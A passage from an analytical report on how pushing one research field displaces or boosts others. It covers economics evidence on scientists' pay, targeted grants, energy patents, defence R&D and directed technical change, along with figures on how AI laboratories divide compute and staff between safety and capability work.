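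Chips are not perfectly interchangeable either. Some run a developer's models on a cloud partner's service, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* warns that the developer may be unable to reassign them to research. Even when a company controls its compute, whatever it moves out of capability research may not go to safety. In an invented example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), capability work falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute, and customers end up with 51 per cent.

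An outside group that rents chips for safety research draws on a wider market. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, organizations other than the leading laboratories use much of the world's AI compute, and the global stock roughly tripled in 2025. The group might therefore rent newly made chips, or chips that an advertising company would otherwise have used, with almost no effect on capability research at the leading laboratories. That could change if those laboratories keep growing faster than the industry.

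### What laboratories report

Few public figures show how AI companies divide their resources, and most come from the companies. Anthropic reported that about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* dates to 13–20 July 2026. The share was about 12 per cent within the research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability, so the safety figures are conservative by its own definitions. But the week may have been unusual, and Anthropic decided which work counted as safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as a regular public measure, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor it.

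Safety also uses compute outside research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports OpenAI's statement that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent to compute needs. On a fixed set of chips, that overhead would leave a sixth less compute for the work being monitored. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates from reported figures that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and half for serving users. That estimate comes from outside the company, but it doesn't separate safety from capability.

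For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and websites and found that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3 per cent, worked full time on safety. The first three companies called the estimate too low but gave no figures of their own. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* counts publications instead, using a language model to sort titles by topic. Its results probably reflect researchers' time better for Google DeepMind, which lists its papers in an index, than for OpenAI and Anthropic, where the count relies on website posts.

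None of these shares shows where the next researcher or chip would come from. Anthropic gave a more direct example late in 2026. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train its models and run them for users, and was moving more than 100 others. These people came largely from the riskier neighbouring field, like the 20 virus researchers in the foundation's table.

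ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) covers a delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic announced at the same time as the transfers. Anthropic attributed the delay to stricter safety and security requirements, so its length doesn't measure how much the transfers slowed capability research. The teams that lost people may also hand some of their work to agents. To measure the loss to capability research, an outside evaluator would need each team's headcount and compute before and after the move.

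## What surges in one field have done to others

Economists have compared research before and after several large pushes, most of them in American defence, energy and medical research. All these comparisons are hard to interpret because governments and companies spend more on a field when it looks promising or urgent, and such a field would probably have grown anyway. If cancer patents rise after cancer grants do, an earlier discovery may have caused both. The better studies therefore use changes in funding that had nothing to do with the field's prospects. Economists call the source of such a change an instrument, and the reliability of these studies depends heavily on how strong their instruments are.

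### Higher pay for the same people

A surge in funding can raise researchers' pay without adding much research. Salaries make up most spending on research and development (R&D), and Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers*, describes the supply of scientists as quite inelastic, meaning that higher pay brings in few extra people. Using wage data from a large survey of American households, he found that government R&D spending raised scientists' wages significantly, particularly for those in defence-related work, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. The journalist Postrel reports in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, had no such rise. This supports Goolsbee's explanation, because a general boom in engineering would probably have raised their pay too.

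Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Read literally, this means a programme that seemed to buy 100 units of extra research bought between 67 and 77. Companies that receive no government money, such as computer manufacturers, also lose because they have to pay their engineers more. Goolsbee inferred this loss from the rise in wages, so his evidence is stronger on pay than on the inventions that companies gave up.

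Goolsbee thought the supply of scientists was unresponsive. If the supply of sensor researchers were equally unresponsive, S in the foundation's model would be below 1. With D still at 1, the foundation's 100 posts would add fewer than 50 researchers to the field, rather than the staff's figure of 75. But Goolsbee was writing about science and engineering broadly, and an existing microbiologist may move to sensors readily if the terms are good enough.

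### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, has estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change the direction of their research. He studied scientists who seek funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. The NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own projects, but it sometimes invites applications on a topic it chooses. Myers modelled who responds to these invitations, accounting for competition among applicants. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), he concluded that even a small change of direction requires "a substantial amount of funding in expectation". The expected amount is the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a $2 million award with a one-in-ten chance is worth $200,000 to an applicant.

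In an earlier draft, Myers estimated that it takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018). Those figures imply a starting point of about $333,000 a year. The published article's abstract gives no cost estimate, so a funder should treat the draft's figures as rough.

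Scientists responded far more to calls that were close to their existing work, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the article.

Myers also checked whether the money changed the winners' research. In his account for LSE, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he compares scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their publications were closer to the aims of the call. Because the two groups should otherwise have been similar, this is good evidence that a targeted grant changes research. The comparison doesn't measure how much the winners' old subjects lost.

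Those losses may be larger than the number of departing researchers would suggest. Myers found that targeted funding calls might more than repay their extra cost because more productive scientists pursue them. If a call draws those scientists away from a neighbouring subject, that subject loses more with each departure than it would if an average researcher left.

The foundation's interviews suggested that the grant would take 25 people from advertising software and 20 from the virus laboratories. Myers's results give reason to suspect that more of them will come from nearby fields. If ten of the 25 came from virus laboratories instead, the loss to that field would rise from 20 to 30. Vaccine research is also a nearby field, so the interviews alone are not enough for the staff to conclude that it will lose hardly anyone. Still, Myers studied people already competing for NIH grants. New graduates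 have much less work to abandon and should be cheaper to attract.

### Energy research and the patents it replaced

In the working paper *Where Does Energy R&D Come From*, David Popp and Richard Newell (2009) first looked for shifts in research money between industries. They used American survey data on 16 industries from 1983 to 1997, and on seven of them back to 1973 to include the energy crises. If energy research drew money from unrelated industries, R&D in those industries should have fallen when companies across the economy spent more on energy research. Popp and Newell found no sign that it did.

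Their figures support this better for some industries than for others. Eleven industries spent less than 5 per cent of their R&D on energy. In the main estimate for this group, an extra dollar of energy research anywhere in the economy barely changed an industry's R&D in the same year, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 11 cents to a gain of about 12. A loss of 11 cents in each of the eleven industries would add up to more than the original dollar, so the estimate is compatible with anything from complete displacement to a large gain.

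The estimates are more precise for the five industries that did hardly any energy research, including food, paper and textiles. When Popp and Newell added a stronger instrument, the margin of error for each of these industries ran from a loss of about 1 cent to a gain of about 11 cents for each extra dollar of energy research. If all five were at the bottom of that range, they would together have lost only about 5 cents per dollar. So the energy surge probably took very little from distant industries. Its effect on closer ones, such as chemicals and machinery, is much less certain.

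In industries that did a lot of energy research, total R&D did not clearly rise when energy research rose. These industries may have cut other research, or the rise may have been too small to detect. Each extra dollar of energy research was spread over many industries, and even oil refining, which did the most, usually received only about 27 cents of it. The data couldn't rule out a rise of that size.

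Companies don't publish their R&D spending by subject, so Popp and Newell used patents to study what happened inside them. They looked at patents applied for between 1970 and 1999 by 31 companies working on alternative energy, which here includes wind and solar power, fuel cells and making liquid fuel from coal. Each additional alternative-energy patent was associated with roughly one fewer patent of another kind, after allowing for the company's sales, capital and debt.

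Popp's later summary for general readers, *Where does energy R&D come from*, presents this one-for-one exchange without qualification, but the working paper is more cautious. The result was statistically significant when Popp and Newell controlled for differences between years. It lost significance when they used a steady trend instead, and also when they left out the company's patents from the previous year. Several of the instrumental variables were weak. They found no displacement in a sample of 13 car companies, but had less confidence in that result because the sample was smaller.

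The 31 companies were also unusual. Popp and Newell left out specialist firms, because a company that only makes fuel cells has no other research to cut. They also left out diversified giants such as General Electric, because energy patents were too small a share of their total to show an effect. The remaining companies held 11 per cent of all alternative-energy patents. Popp regards displacement as no concern in the many small firms, which is right as far as a firm's own projects go. But a small firm may hire its engineers from an oil company or a university, and comparing patents within firms would miss the loss to those employers.

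Popp and Newell then examined patents from twelve oil refiners, including Chevron, Mobil and Texaco, to find out which kinds declined as alternative energy patents increased. They sorted the patents into seven groups and compared the groups' shares of the total from year to year. When the share for alternative energy was high, the share for refining tended to be low, with a correlation of −0.70 (−1 would mean that the two moved in exactly opposite directions). In 1973–87, the years around the energy crises, the correlation between the shares for alternative energy and well drilling was −0.65. The research that declined was therefore largely research that helps companies produce fossil fuels.

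Popp and Newell acknowledge that this part of the evidence is only suggestive. Shares have to add up to 100 per cent, so one group's share can fall just because another group grows. If a company with 90 refining patents and 10 in alternative energy doubles the 10, refining's share drops from 90 to 82 per cent with no loss of refining patents. When Popp and Newell compared the numbers of patents instead, all the correlations were positive. This is partly because a company's patents of every kind tend to rise and fall with its income, but the numbers don't show refining research shrinking as alternative energy grew.

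Popp and Newell used later citations to judge how useful the patents were to other inventors. Alternative-energy patents received 15 per cent more citations than the same companies' other patents. Among the refiners, the gap between alternative-energy and refining patents was only 7 per cent, which could easily have been due to chance. So inventors probably lost about as much useful knowledge as they gained, patent for patent. The reason to welcome the exchange is its effect on the environment, which citations don't measure.

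Popp and Newell's working paper and its published version give different reasons why companies traded one kind of research for another. In 2009 they thought a shortage of money might be partly responsible, because companies with higher sales went on to patent more. In *Where does energy R&D come from*, Popp and Newell (2012) attribute the trade to companies moving research to wherever it was most profitable. The difference matters to a funder because a grant for energy work might save a refining project that a company would otherwise drop for lack of money, but probably wouldn't save one dropped because refining had become less attractive.

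Rules, like prices, can displace research. Popp and Newell cite a survey by Roediger-Schluga in which most of the Austrian companies had cancelled or postponed other R&D to meet a deadline for new limits on solvent emissions. Drawing on Goolsbee's results, Popp recommends that governments raise energy research budgets steadily instead of in bursts, so that more people have reason to train as researchers.

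The foundation could follow this advice by funding 20 posts in the first year and adding 20 more each year. Pay would rise more slowly, and new graduates would have time to arrive. But the foundation would fund only 300 researcher-years by the end of year 5, against 500 if it filled all the posts at once, and the sensor would come later.

### Public money that attracts private research

The studies so far mostly concern losses, but a grant can also make other people's research more worthwhile. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) examines whether NIH grants led drug and biotechnology companies to patent more, or merely paid for work the companies would have done themselves.

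They used the way the NIH chooses grants. About 180 committees, each expert in one kind of science, score the applications. The NIH's institutes, most of which deal with a disease or a part of the body, then fund applications in order of rank until the money runs out. An application just above the cut-off is likely to be about as good as one just below it, so a research area that happens to have several applications just above the cut-off receives a windfall.

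Suppose the cancer institute has ten applications close to its cut-off, each for $2 million. Five concern cell signalling and five concern the physiology of tumours. If chance alone decided, half the applications in each area would succeed on average, bringing each area $5 million. Instead, two cell-signalling applications and three tumour-physiology applications succeed, so cell signalling receives $1 million less than expected and tumour physiology $1 million more. Azoulay and colleagues calculated these differences for more than 14,000 combinations of disease, science and year, and compared the patents that followed.

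If the windfalls came from luck, areas that did well one year should not keep doing well. Azoulay and colleagues found that windfalls in the previous or following year didn't predict an area's funding. Among funded applications near the line, higher-ranked ones weren't associated with more publications or patents either. Both checks support the assumption that applications near the line were of similar quality.

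To detect displacement, the researchers counted all private patents in subjects close to the funded research, whether or not the patents cited it. Each extra $10 million of NIH funding led to about 2.7 more private patents, or roughly one for every two or three grants. The total wouldn't have changed if companies had just let the NIH take over their work, so the gain outweighed any displacement within those subjects.

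The size of the gain is uncertain, with a standard error of about 1.4 patents and a 95 per cent range from about zero to 5.3. Simpler comparisons that don't use the windfalls gave more precise estimates, between 3.2 and 3.7 patents, but they are more open to the objection that the NIH and the companies were both chasing the same promising ideas. The two methods agree fairly well, which makes a gain more likely than the windfall result alone would.

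The method of counting also matters. A patent cites 14 publications on average, and the team's broader measure of relatedness often links it to hundreds of research areas. Azoulay and colleagues divided the credit for each patent among the areas linked to it. When they instead gave each area full credit, the same $10 million appeared to produce 446 patents. They rightly considered this figure implausible, because it counts each patent once for every area linked to it. The funders of the sensor test site had the same problem when each claimed all 90 units.

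Companies could patent more even while spending less on research. Azoulay and colleagues point out that scientists trained on NIH money may take jobs in companies and patent there, and that public research may show companies which projects to avoid. The count also would not have shown a fall in patents on an unrelated subject if a company had moved staff away from it.

The windfall method also leaves out most of the movement of scientists that Myers studied, because applicants had already chosen their subjects and written their proposals by the time an area received its windfall. An announced five-year programme gives people time to change fields to win the money, so the foundation's grant could cause more displacement than an unexpected NIH windfall of the same size.

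About half of the patents that followed from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. A funder who counted results only in the target field would have missed them. A large part of what the foundation's sensor researchers discover may likewise be used in other fields, with good or bad effects.

Military research provides a larger test. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) studied industries in several rich countries and individual companies in France. They used predicted changes in defence R&D as an instrument, because military budgets depend more on wars and politics than on whether, say, the chemical industry is about to make a breakthrough. When government R&D for an industry or company rose by 10 per cent, private R&D there rose by 5 to 6 per cent on average, or by 4.3 per cent in another version of the analysis.

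These percentages can mislead a funder who reads them as dollars. If companies in an industry spend $100 million a year on research and the government spends $20 million, a 10 per cent increase in government money costs $2 million, and companies add $5–6 million in response. If the government spends $100 million and companies $20 million, the same percentage increase costs $10 million and companies add only $1–1.2 million. The effect could be smaller still for air sensors, which have little private research.

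If government spending raises wages, as Goolsbee's results suggest, private companies may spend more on R&D simply because the same scientists cost more. Moretti and his co-authors examined both employment and wages, and their results suggest that the extra private spending reflected more R&D jobs as well as higher pay. Both findings can be true, because higher wages help draw people into the favoured industry and hurt companies outside it. In a country with a limited number of engineers, crowding in at aircraft manufacturers may leave fewer engineers for a company that makes medical scanners.

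In their journal article *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) found that private R&D in the same industry also rose outside the country that spent the money, and that the extra private research raised productivity. But these gains within an industry don't show what happened to other industries that wanted the same staff.

Pallante, Russo and Roventini compared American states from 1968 to 2017 and found a much smaller response to defence spending. According to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021), they estimated that a 1 per cent increase in military R&D led to 0.11 to 0.14 per cent more private R&D. That is about a quarter of what Moretti and colleagues found for the same percentage increase. Private research rose in both studies, but one compares states and the other compares industries and firms, so neither figure is a safe default for a new programme.

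The broadest evidence covers the whole economy. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) classified all significant changes in the research budgets of five major American agencies since the Second World War by the reasons for them. Increases in non-defence research funding led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher productivity across the business sector. In their December 2025 version, they estimate the return at 140 to 210 per cent.

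The rise in productivity across the business sector is good evidence that, on average, the gains from public research exceeded the losses from displacement. If public research had merely taken scientists from equally useful private work, productivity should not have risen. But we can infer little from this about any one programme. Productivity figures also weight each field as the market does, so a cheaper method of engineering viruses would count as a gain if a drug company found it useful.

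### Why COVID-19 is hard to interpret

In 2020 many researchers turned to COVID-19 within weeks, and some trials of treatments for other diseases stopped recruiting patients. The shift in research may have displaced some of this work, but the pandemic also disrupted it directly, as universities closed laboratories and hospitals kept patients away to protect them from infection. A cancer trial might have stopped because its doctors were working on COVID-19 or because its patients couldn't safely come in. Only the first would be an effect of the shift in research, but a fall in the number of cancer papers or trials would include both.

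One way to separate the effect of laboratory closures from displacement by COVID-19 research is to compare two subjects that depended equally on open laboratories but differed in how close they were to work on the virus. Closures should have hurt both about equally, so if the closer subject lost more, the difference is probably displacement. Myers's results suggest that it would lose more, since scientists prefer to move to nearby topics. The comparison would also have to allow for journals that published COVID-19 papers faster than other papers, which could make the shift in research look larger than it was.

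A field can return to its usual pace without making up the work it lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field usually publishes 100 papers a month, drops to 80 for a year, and then returns to 100. It is still 240 papers behind, and it catches up only if it publishes more than 100 a month for a time. Some of the missing papers may only be late, because a paused trial can resume. But a researcher who stays in virology is a lasting loss to her old field unless somebody replaces her.

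A funder planning for the next emergency can't use the total fall in other research during 2020 to estimate how much research an emergency programme would displace, because the pandemic would have caused some of that fall even without a research programme.

### What the AI boom takes and gives

The AI boom is still under way, and it competes with other research for people, investment and computing equipment. Goolsbee's earlier work on defence suggests that universities and hospitals will have to pay more for people with machine learning skills, or do without them. Myers's earlier results suggest that the people who move into AI will come mainly from subjects close to it.

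When a professor leaves for an AI company, the university may hire someone almost as good, or it may lose a whole research group, so counting departures would not measure the loss. The same was true of resignations from the virus laboratories in the foundation's example. A better measure would compare the output over time of departments whose staff had the skills AI companies wanted with that of similar departments whose staff lacked them. A general cut in public grants during the same period would affect both groups and largely cancel out.

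Venture capital figures need the same care as the oil refiners' patents. Suppose investors put $100 billion into new companies one year, $20 billion of it into AI, and $150 billion the next year, $70 billion of it into AI. AI's share rises from 20 to 47 per cent, yet all other companies still receive $80 billion. That rise is no evidence that biotechnology lost funding. Even if its funding did fall, higher interest rates or disappointing drug trials could be the reason.

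Computing is different because factories can't expand quickly. Ordinary computers and AI systems both need memory chips, and a manufacturer with a full factory can make more of one kind only by making fewer of another. A genetics laboratory may then pay more for its next computer, even though it never competes with an AI company for staff. A rise in memory prices would be fairly direct evidence of competition if it came from demand for AI chips rather than a fault in a factory, but it wouldn't show how much research the laboratory gave up. The shortage may ease as manufacturers build more factories.

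But other sciences have also gained from AI tools. In a large study, Hao and co-authors found that individual scientists who use AI produce more, while science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. The comparison of individuals probably overstates the tools' benefit somewhat, because energetic or well-funded scientists may adopt them sooner. The narrowing is harder to explain this way, although AI may also spread first in subjects that were already becoming crowded.

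If AI does cause the narrowing, it displaces research without anyone changing jobs. Suppose ten scientists each study a different disease, and AI tools work well only for the three diseases with plenty of data. All ten move to those three and write twice as many papers, but the other seven diseases lose their only researcher. A table of recruits like the foundation's would show no loss, because every scientist still has the same employer and job title.

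The table sets out the main surges. A dash means that the evidence doesn't identify a loser.

| Surge | Input in short supply | Fields that lost | Fields that gained | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government R&D, especially defence (Goolsbee) | Scientists and engineers | Private research that had to pay higher wages | Defence-related research | Good on pay; lost inventions are inferred |
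| Targeted NIH calls (Myers) | Scientists willing to change subject | Probably subjects close to the call | The subject of the call | Good on switching; losses elsewhere unclear |
| Alternative energy, 1970s onwards (Popp and Newell) | Research effort within energy companies | Refining and perhaps drilling | Alternative energy | Moderate to weak; some weak instruments |
| NIH grants, 1980 onwards (Azoulay and colleagues) | Grant money | — | Private research on the same disease and on others | Strong design, imprecise estimate |
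| Defence R&D in rich countries (Moretti and colleagues) | R&D staff | — | The same industries, at home and abroad | Fairly strong on private R&D; size varies between studies |
| COVID-19 research | Doctors, laboratory time and trial patients | Probably other medical research | Work on the virus | Weak on displacement, because closures came at the same time |
| AI boom | Machine-learning skills, memory and computing | Possibly university research and topics with little data | AI, and sciences that can use its tools | Mostly trends and associations; causes uncertain |

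## How progress in one field changes the rewards and tools of another

A push to speed up one field can also slow or speed another without taking any of its staff or money. It can change the rewards for research there, and it can produce methods that researchers there can use.

### Which technology researchers choose to improve

Inventors choose what to work on partly by what it pays, which economists study as directed technical change. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) described two opposing forces. The price effect makes it profitable to improve scarce things, because they sell for more, while the market-size effect makes it profitable to improve abundant things, because more people can use the improvement.

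The balance between them depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio in which they buy two goods when the ratio of the prices changes by 1 per cent. Economists call the goods substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, applied these ideas to energy. In their model, a fixed number of scientists decide each year whether to improve the machines that produce clean energy or those that produce dirty energy. If scientists are equally likely to succeed at either, the reward for clean research compared with dirty research is

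clean reward ÷ dirty reward = P^(1/(1−α)) × L × A

P is the price of clean energy divided by the price of dirty energy, and it gives the price effect. L is the number of workers in clean energy divided by the number in dirty energy, and it gives the market-size effect. A is the productivity of clean-energy machines divided by that of dirty-energy machines. It appears because scientists build on existing machines, and a 10 per cent improvement to a good machine is worth more than the same improvement to a poor one. α is the share of production costs spent on machines.

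Prices and employment depend on productivity, and once they have adjusted to it, the right-hand side is roughly A^((1−α)(ε−1)). If ε is above 1, the exponent is positive and research is more profitable in the more advanced technology, while if ε is below 1, it is more profitable in the less advanced one.

Suppose clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones and α is 0.5. The reward for clean research, relative to dirty research, then works out as follows:

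| | Substitutes (ε = 3) | Complements (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Price effect | × 2 | × 2 |
| Productivity of existing machines | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Market-size effect | × 0.5 | × 1.19 |
| Combined | 0.5 | 1.19 |

The higher price of clean energy exactly offsets the disadvantage of starting with worse machines, so market size decides the result. Buyers who can easily switch will mostly use dirty energy, leaving few customers for a better clean machine. When buyers need both kinds, more workers have to go into producing the harder kind, which raises demand for the machines they use.

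With ε at 3, all the scientists work on dirty machines, the gap widens, and next year they have even less reason to switch. A subsidy that more than doubles the profit from clean research would make them switch. If clean machines then improve by 10 per cent a year while dirty ones don't improve, the clean machines catch up during the eighth year. The subsidy can then end, because clean research is now more profitable without it. But if the government waits five years, dirty machines will be 3.2 times as productive as clean ones, and the subsidy will have to more than triple the profit and last into a thirteenth year.

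When two technologies are complements, scientists work on the lagging one until it catches up, then divide their efforts between the two. They would do this without a subsidy, and a temporary subsidy doesn't change the long-run division.

Even if every scientist moves to clean research, the dirty industry may keep growing, because cheap clean energy makes the economy richer and a richer economy may buy more dirty energy. Acemoglu and colleagues show that dirty production stops growing only if ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 2 in this example. If ε were 1.5 and clean machines improved by 10 per cent a year, dirty production would still grow by about 2.4 per cent a year in the long run. A funder who hopes that a protective technology will replace a dangerous one therefore needs the two to be close substitutes.

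### Shale gas and green patents

Stored solar power can do most of what coal power does, so Acemoglu and colleagues thought an ε well above 1 was realistic for energy. If they are right, a windfall for fossil fuels should draw researchers away from renewables. The American shale gas boom offers a test, because new drilling methods raised US gas production by half between 2007 and 2018.

*Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) reports that renewables' share of American patent applications fell from 1.9 per cent in 2009 to 0.8 per cent in 2016. Over the same years, American inventors' filings for green patents, which also cover nuclear power and biofuels, fell from 2,955 to 860.

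They also compared gas prices and patents across about 30 countries from 1978 to 2016. When gas was 1 per cent cheaper in a country, the ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents by its inventors was about 0.25 per cent lower two years later. At that rate, halving the price of gas would lower the ratio by about 16 per cent. American green filings fell by 71 per cent, so cheap gas at home probably explains only part of the fall, even though the two measures differ. However, the estimate leaves out any response that all countries shared, and cheap American gas may have discouraged inventors elsewhere too. The team treats the result as a correlation and mentions that inventors may have used up the easier ideas in green technology.

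Green patenting also fell in France and Germany, which don't produce shale gas. Inventors there sell equipment to America, so the boom could have affected them, but a worldwide cause unrelated to gas would have produced the same pattern.

Lazkano, Feng and Ayasli (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Does the Shale Gas Revolution Hinder Clean Energy Innovation?* by comparing changes in North America with changes elsewhere. Using 337,009 patent applications from 134 countries, they found that the boom lowered North America's ratio of green to fossil-fuel electricity patents by 1.60. As with the oil refiners' shares, this ratio can fall simply because the other group, fossil-fuel patents, grew. That probably explains part of the result, since fossil-fuel patents' share of the total rose and the green share fell only slightly.

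Popp, Pless and Haščič found that clean-energy start-ups also became rarer from about 2010. They give some evidence that one reason was that research on existing technologies had succeeded. An earlier draft of their work, *Innovation and Entrepreneurship in the Energy Sector*, lists other possible causes, including new regulations, diminishing returns and a bubble in clean-technology investment. Shale gas probably redirected some research, but these studies don't establish that it caused most of the fall.

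A modest shift in research can still matter if it lasts. Gas emits less carbon than coal, and the 2024 paper estimates that the gas boom cut emissions from American electricity by about 4.5 per cent in the short run. In its projections, the loss of green research eventually outweighs this gain, and emissions in 2100 are 30 to 35 per cent higher than they would have been without the boom. These figures depend on assumptions about policy and research over many decades, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

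The foundation could cause a similar problem within protective technology. If every hospital buys a moderately good sensor, there may be too few customers left to justify developing a much better one.

### Replacing a dangerous technology or making it more usable

Solar panels can replace coal because both produce electricity. But many protective technologies do a different job from the dangerous technologies they guard against, and some make the dangerous ones easier to use. For example, a virology laboratory that can detect a leak within minutes may get insurance for experiments that no insurer would otherwise cover.

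A funder can ask what would happen to demand for the dangerous technology if the protective one became much cheaper. If a harmless virus gave virologists the same information as a dangerous one, they would have less use for methods of making real viruses spread more easily, so the harmless virus is a substitute for those methods. Cheap leak detectors are a complement, because they would allow more laboratories to engineer viruses, which would give suppliers of engineering equipment more reason to improve it.

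AI has examples of both complements and substitutes. Customers will pay more for a powerful AI agent if they can trust it to follow instructions, so research on reliability tends to complement research on making agents more powerful. A narrow program that predicts protein shapes is a partial substitute for a general agent, since a drug company with such a program has less need of the agent for that task.

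Whether a protective technology is a complement or a substitute also affects the baseline, which is how much protective research would happen without a grant. When it is a complement, progress in the dangerous field makes protective research more profitable, and companies will do some of it anyway. The foundation's grant then brings the research forward by less than it seems to, and if the research succeeds, it enlarges the market for the dangerous technology. When the protective technology is a substitute that lags behind, companies will tend to neglect it. They are then less likely to fund the work themselves, and a grant that closes the gap can permanently change the direction of research.

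This reasoning assumes that somebody pays for protection. Most of the people a leak would kill are not the laboratory's customers, and governments tend to lose interest in pandemics between outbreaks. Companies will therefore do less protective research than the danger warrants, even where it complements something they sell. Such complementary research may still be worth funding if it makes each experiment much safer.

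The foundation's sensor complements virus engineering when a virology laboratory buys it, but has little to do with that market when a hospital does. The staff therefore need separate estimates for the two kinds of buyer.

### Crowded problems and neglected ones

The value of displaced work depends on how many other people are doing it. Researchers often crowd into the same problem, which *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) explains as a race in which the winner gets the whole prize.

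Suppose two laboratories can each choose between a fashionable problem worth 3 units and a dull one worth 1.8. A laboratory working alone on either problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance between them. If both choose the fashionable problem, they can expect 1.5 units in total, or 0.75 each. A laboratory that moved to the dull problem could expect only about 0.68 units, so neither moves, even though one moving would raise their expected total to 1.8.

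The second laboratory to join the fashionable problem collects 0.75 but raises the expected total by only 0.375. The other 0.375 comes from its rival, whose chance of winning falls.

Crowding can be wasteful even when it looks efficient in the short run. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's own example, the dull problem is worth 1 and the laboratories have two rounds. Over a single round, crowding into the fashionable problem and splitting up are equally good. Over two rounds, splitting up at the start is slightly better, yielding an expected total of 2.55 units rather than 2.50, because the fashionable problem keeps its value if nobody solves it in the first round. The laboratories crowd into it anyway, because a laboratory that holds back has to share the benefit of waiting with its rival.

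In a version of the model with many problems, the best allocation of researchers produces up to about 20 per cent more value than competition does. This estimate is rough and based on assumed values, and the losses from competition may be much larger after accounting for researchers moving from one problem to the next. The model also fits races better than it fits fields where people share results as they go, in which an extra researcher may help the others.

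The average output of a researcher is therefore a poor measure of how much output a field loses when one leaves. A laboratory that quit the fashionable problem would reduce expected output by 0.375, half of what it was earning. If the foundation's recruits from advertising software were mostly racing competitors to build the same products, their departure would reduce that field's output only slightly. But if the grant makes sensors fashionable, the recruits may crowd into the same few sensor problems.

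Some technologies have the opposite problem, because nobody can sell them yet. In *Diversity and Technological Progress*, Acemoglu (2012) imagines a scientist who divides her time between a technology already on the market and an alternative that may replace it, as electric cars might replace petrol ones. By the time the alternative sells, somebody may have improved on her version and taken the market. Society then still benefits from her work on the alternative, because the later inventor built on it, but she earns nothing from it.

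Some invented numbers show how large the neglect can be. Suppose there is an even chance that the alternative takes over in the second period, and an even chance that someone improves on her invention before anyone sells it in that period. Each improvement raises quality by 20 per cent, and her chance of success grows with the square root of the time she spends. If she maximises her own income, she gives the alternative about 4 per cent of her time, although about 11 per cent would be best for society. If someone is certain to improve on her invention, she gives the alternative no time, although about 12 per cent would be best for society.

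Acemoglu suggests that differences among researchers partly correct this. Some people work on an unpopular idea because they enjoy it, or because they expect it to become useful sooner than others do. A large grant for other work could draw them away from it.

Suppose the foundation recruits one of 50 researchers working on the same influenza vaccine. The other 49 will probably make most of the discoveries she would have made. If it instead recruits the only person working on a vaccine against a bat virus that has never infected people, that work stops. The table of recruits would show one vaccine researcher lost in both cases, so the staff should also ask applicants who else is working on their current problem.

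### Tracing knowledge between fields

In practice, knowledge often crosses between fields, although in the basic version of the energy model a better gas turbine does nothing to improve a solar panel. Economists usually trace this knowledge through patents. Patents list earlier related inventions, so a vaccine patent that cites a sensor patent suggests that the vaccine's inventor used sensor research.

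Simple citation counts can mislead because large fields produce more citations. Suppose 60 of 6,000 vaccine patents cite the sensor work, as do 10 of 200 patents on engineering viruses. Six times as many vaccine patents cite the work, but a virus-engineering patent is five times as likely to cite it. The count helps show where most of the knowledge went, and the rate shows which field relies more on the sensor work. Economists also compare patents of the same age, since older ones have had longer to collect citations.

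In *Knowledge Spillovers from Clean and Dirty Technologies* (2014), Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen found that clean patents in energy and transport received about 43 per cent more citations than comparable dirty ones. That is well above Popp and Newell's estimate of 15 per cent for alternative energy. If the larger figure is right, moving an inventor from dirty to clean technology gives other inventors more to build on, in addition to any environmental benefit. Clean patents may be cited more partly because clean technologies are newer, and pioneering patents tend to attract citations in any field.

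A patent citation is weak evidence that the inventor learned from the cited work, because patent examiners and lawyers add many references that the inventor never read. In a survey of American inventors published in 2000, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty concluded that perhaps half of all citations involve no real flow of knowledge.

Much knowledge also spreads without being cited. Engineers take methods with them when they change jobs, and AI researchers share many ideas through papers and code. People in secret weapons programmes, who may be the users a funder worries about most, don't publish patents.

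A citation also does not show whether the later invention would have appeared anyway, or whether the world is better for having it sooner. A funder has to decide before the research exists, so its staff can only check who cited similar work in the past. They should then ask specialists in neighbouring fields how they would use the new methods and how a hostile user could.

### Products that arrive along the way

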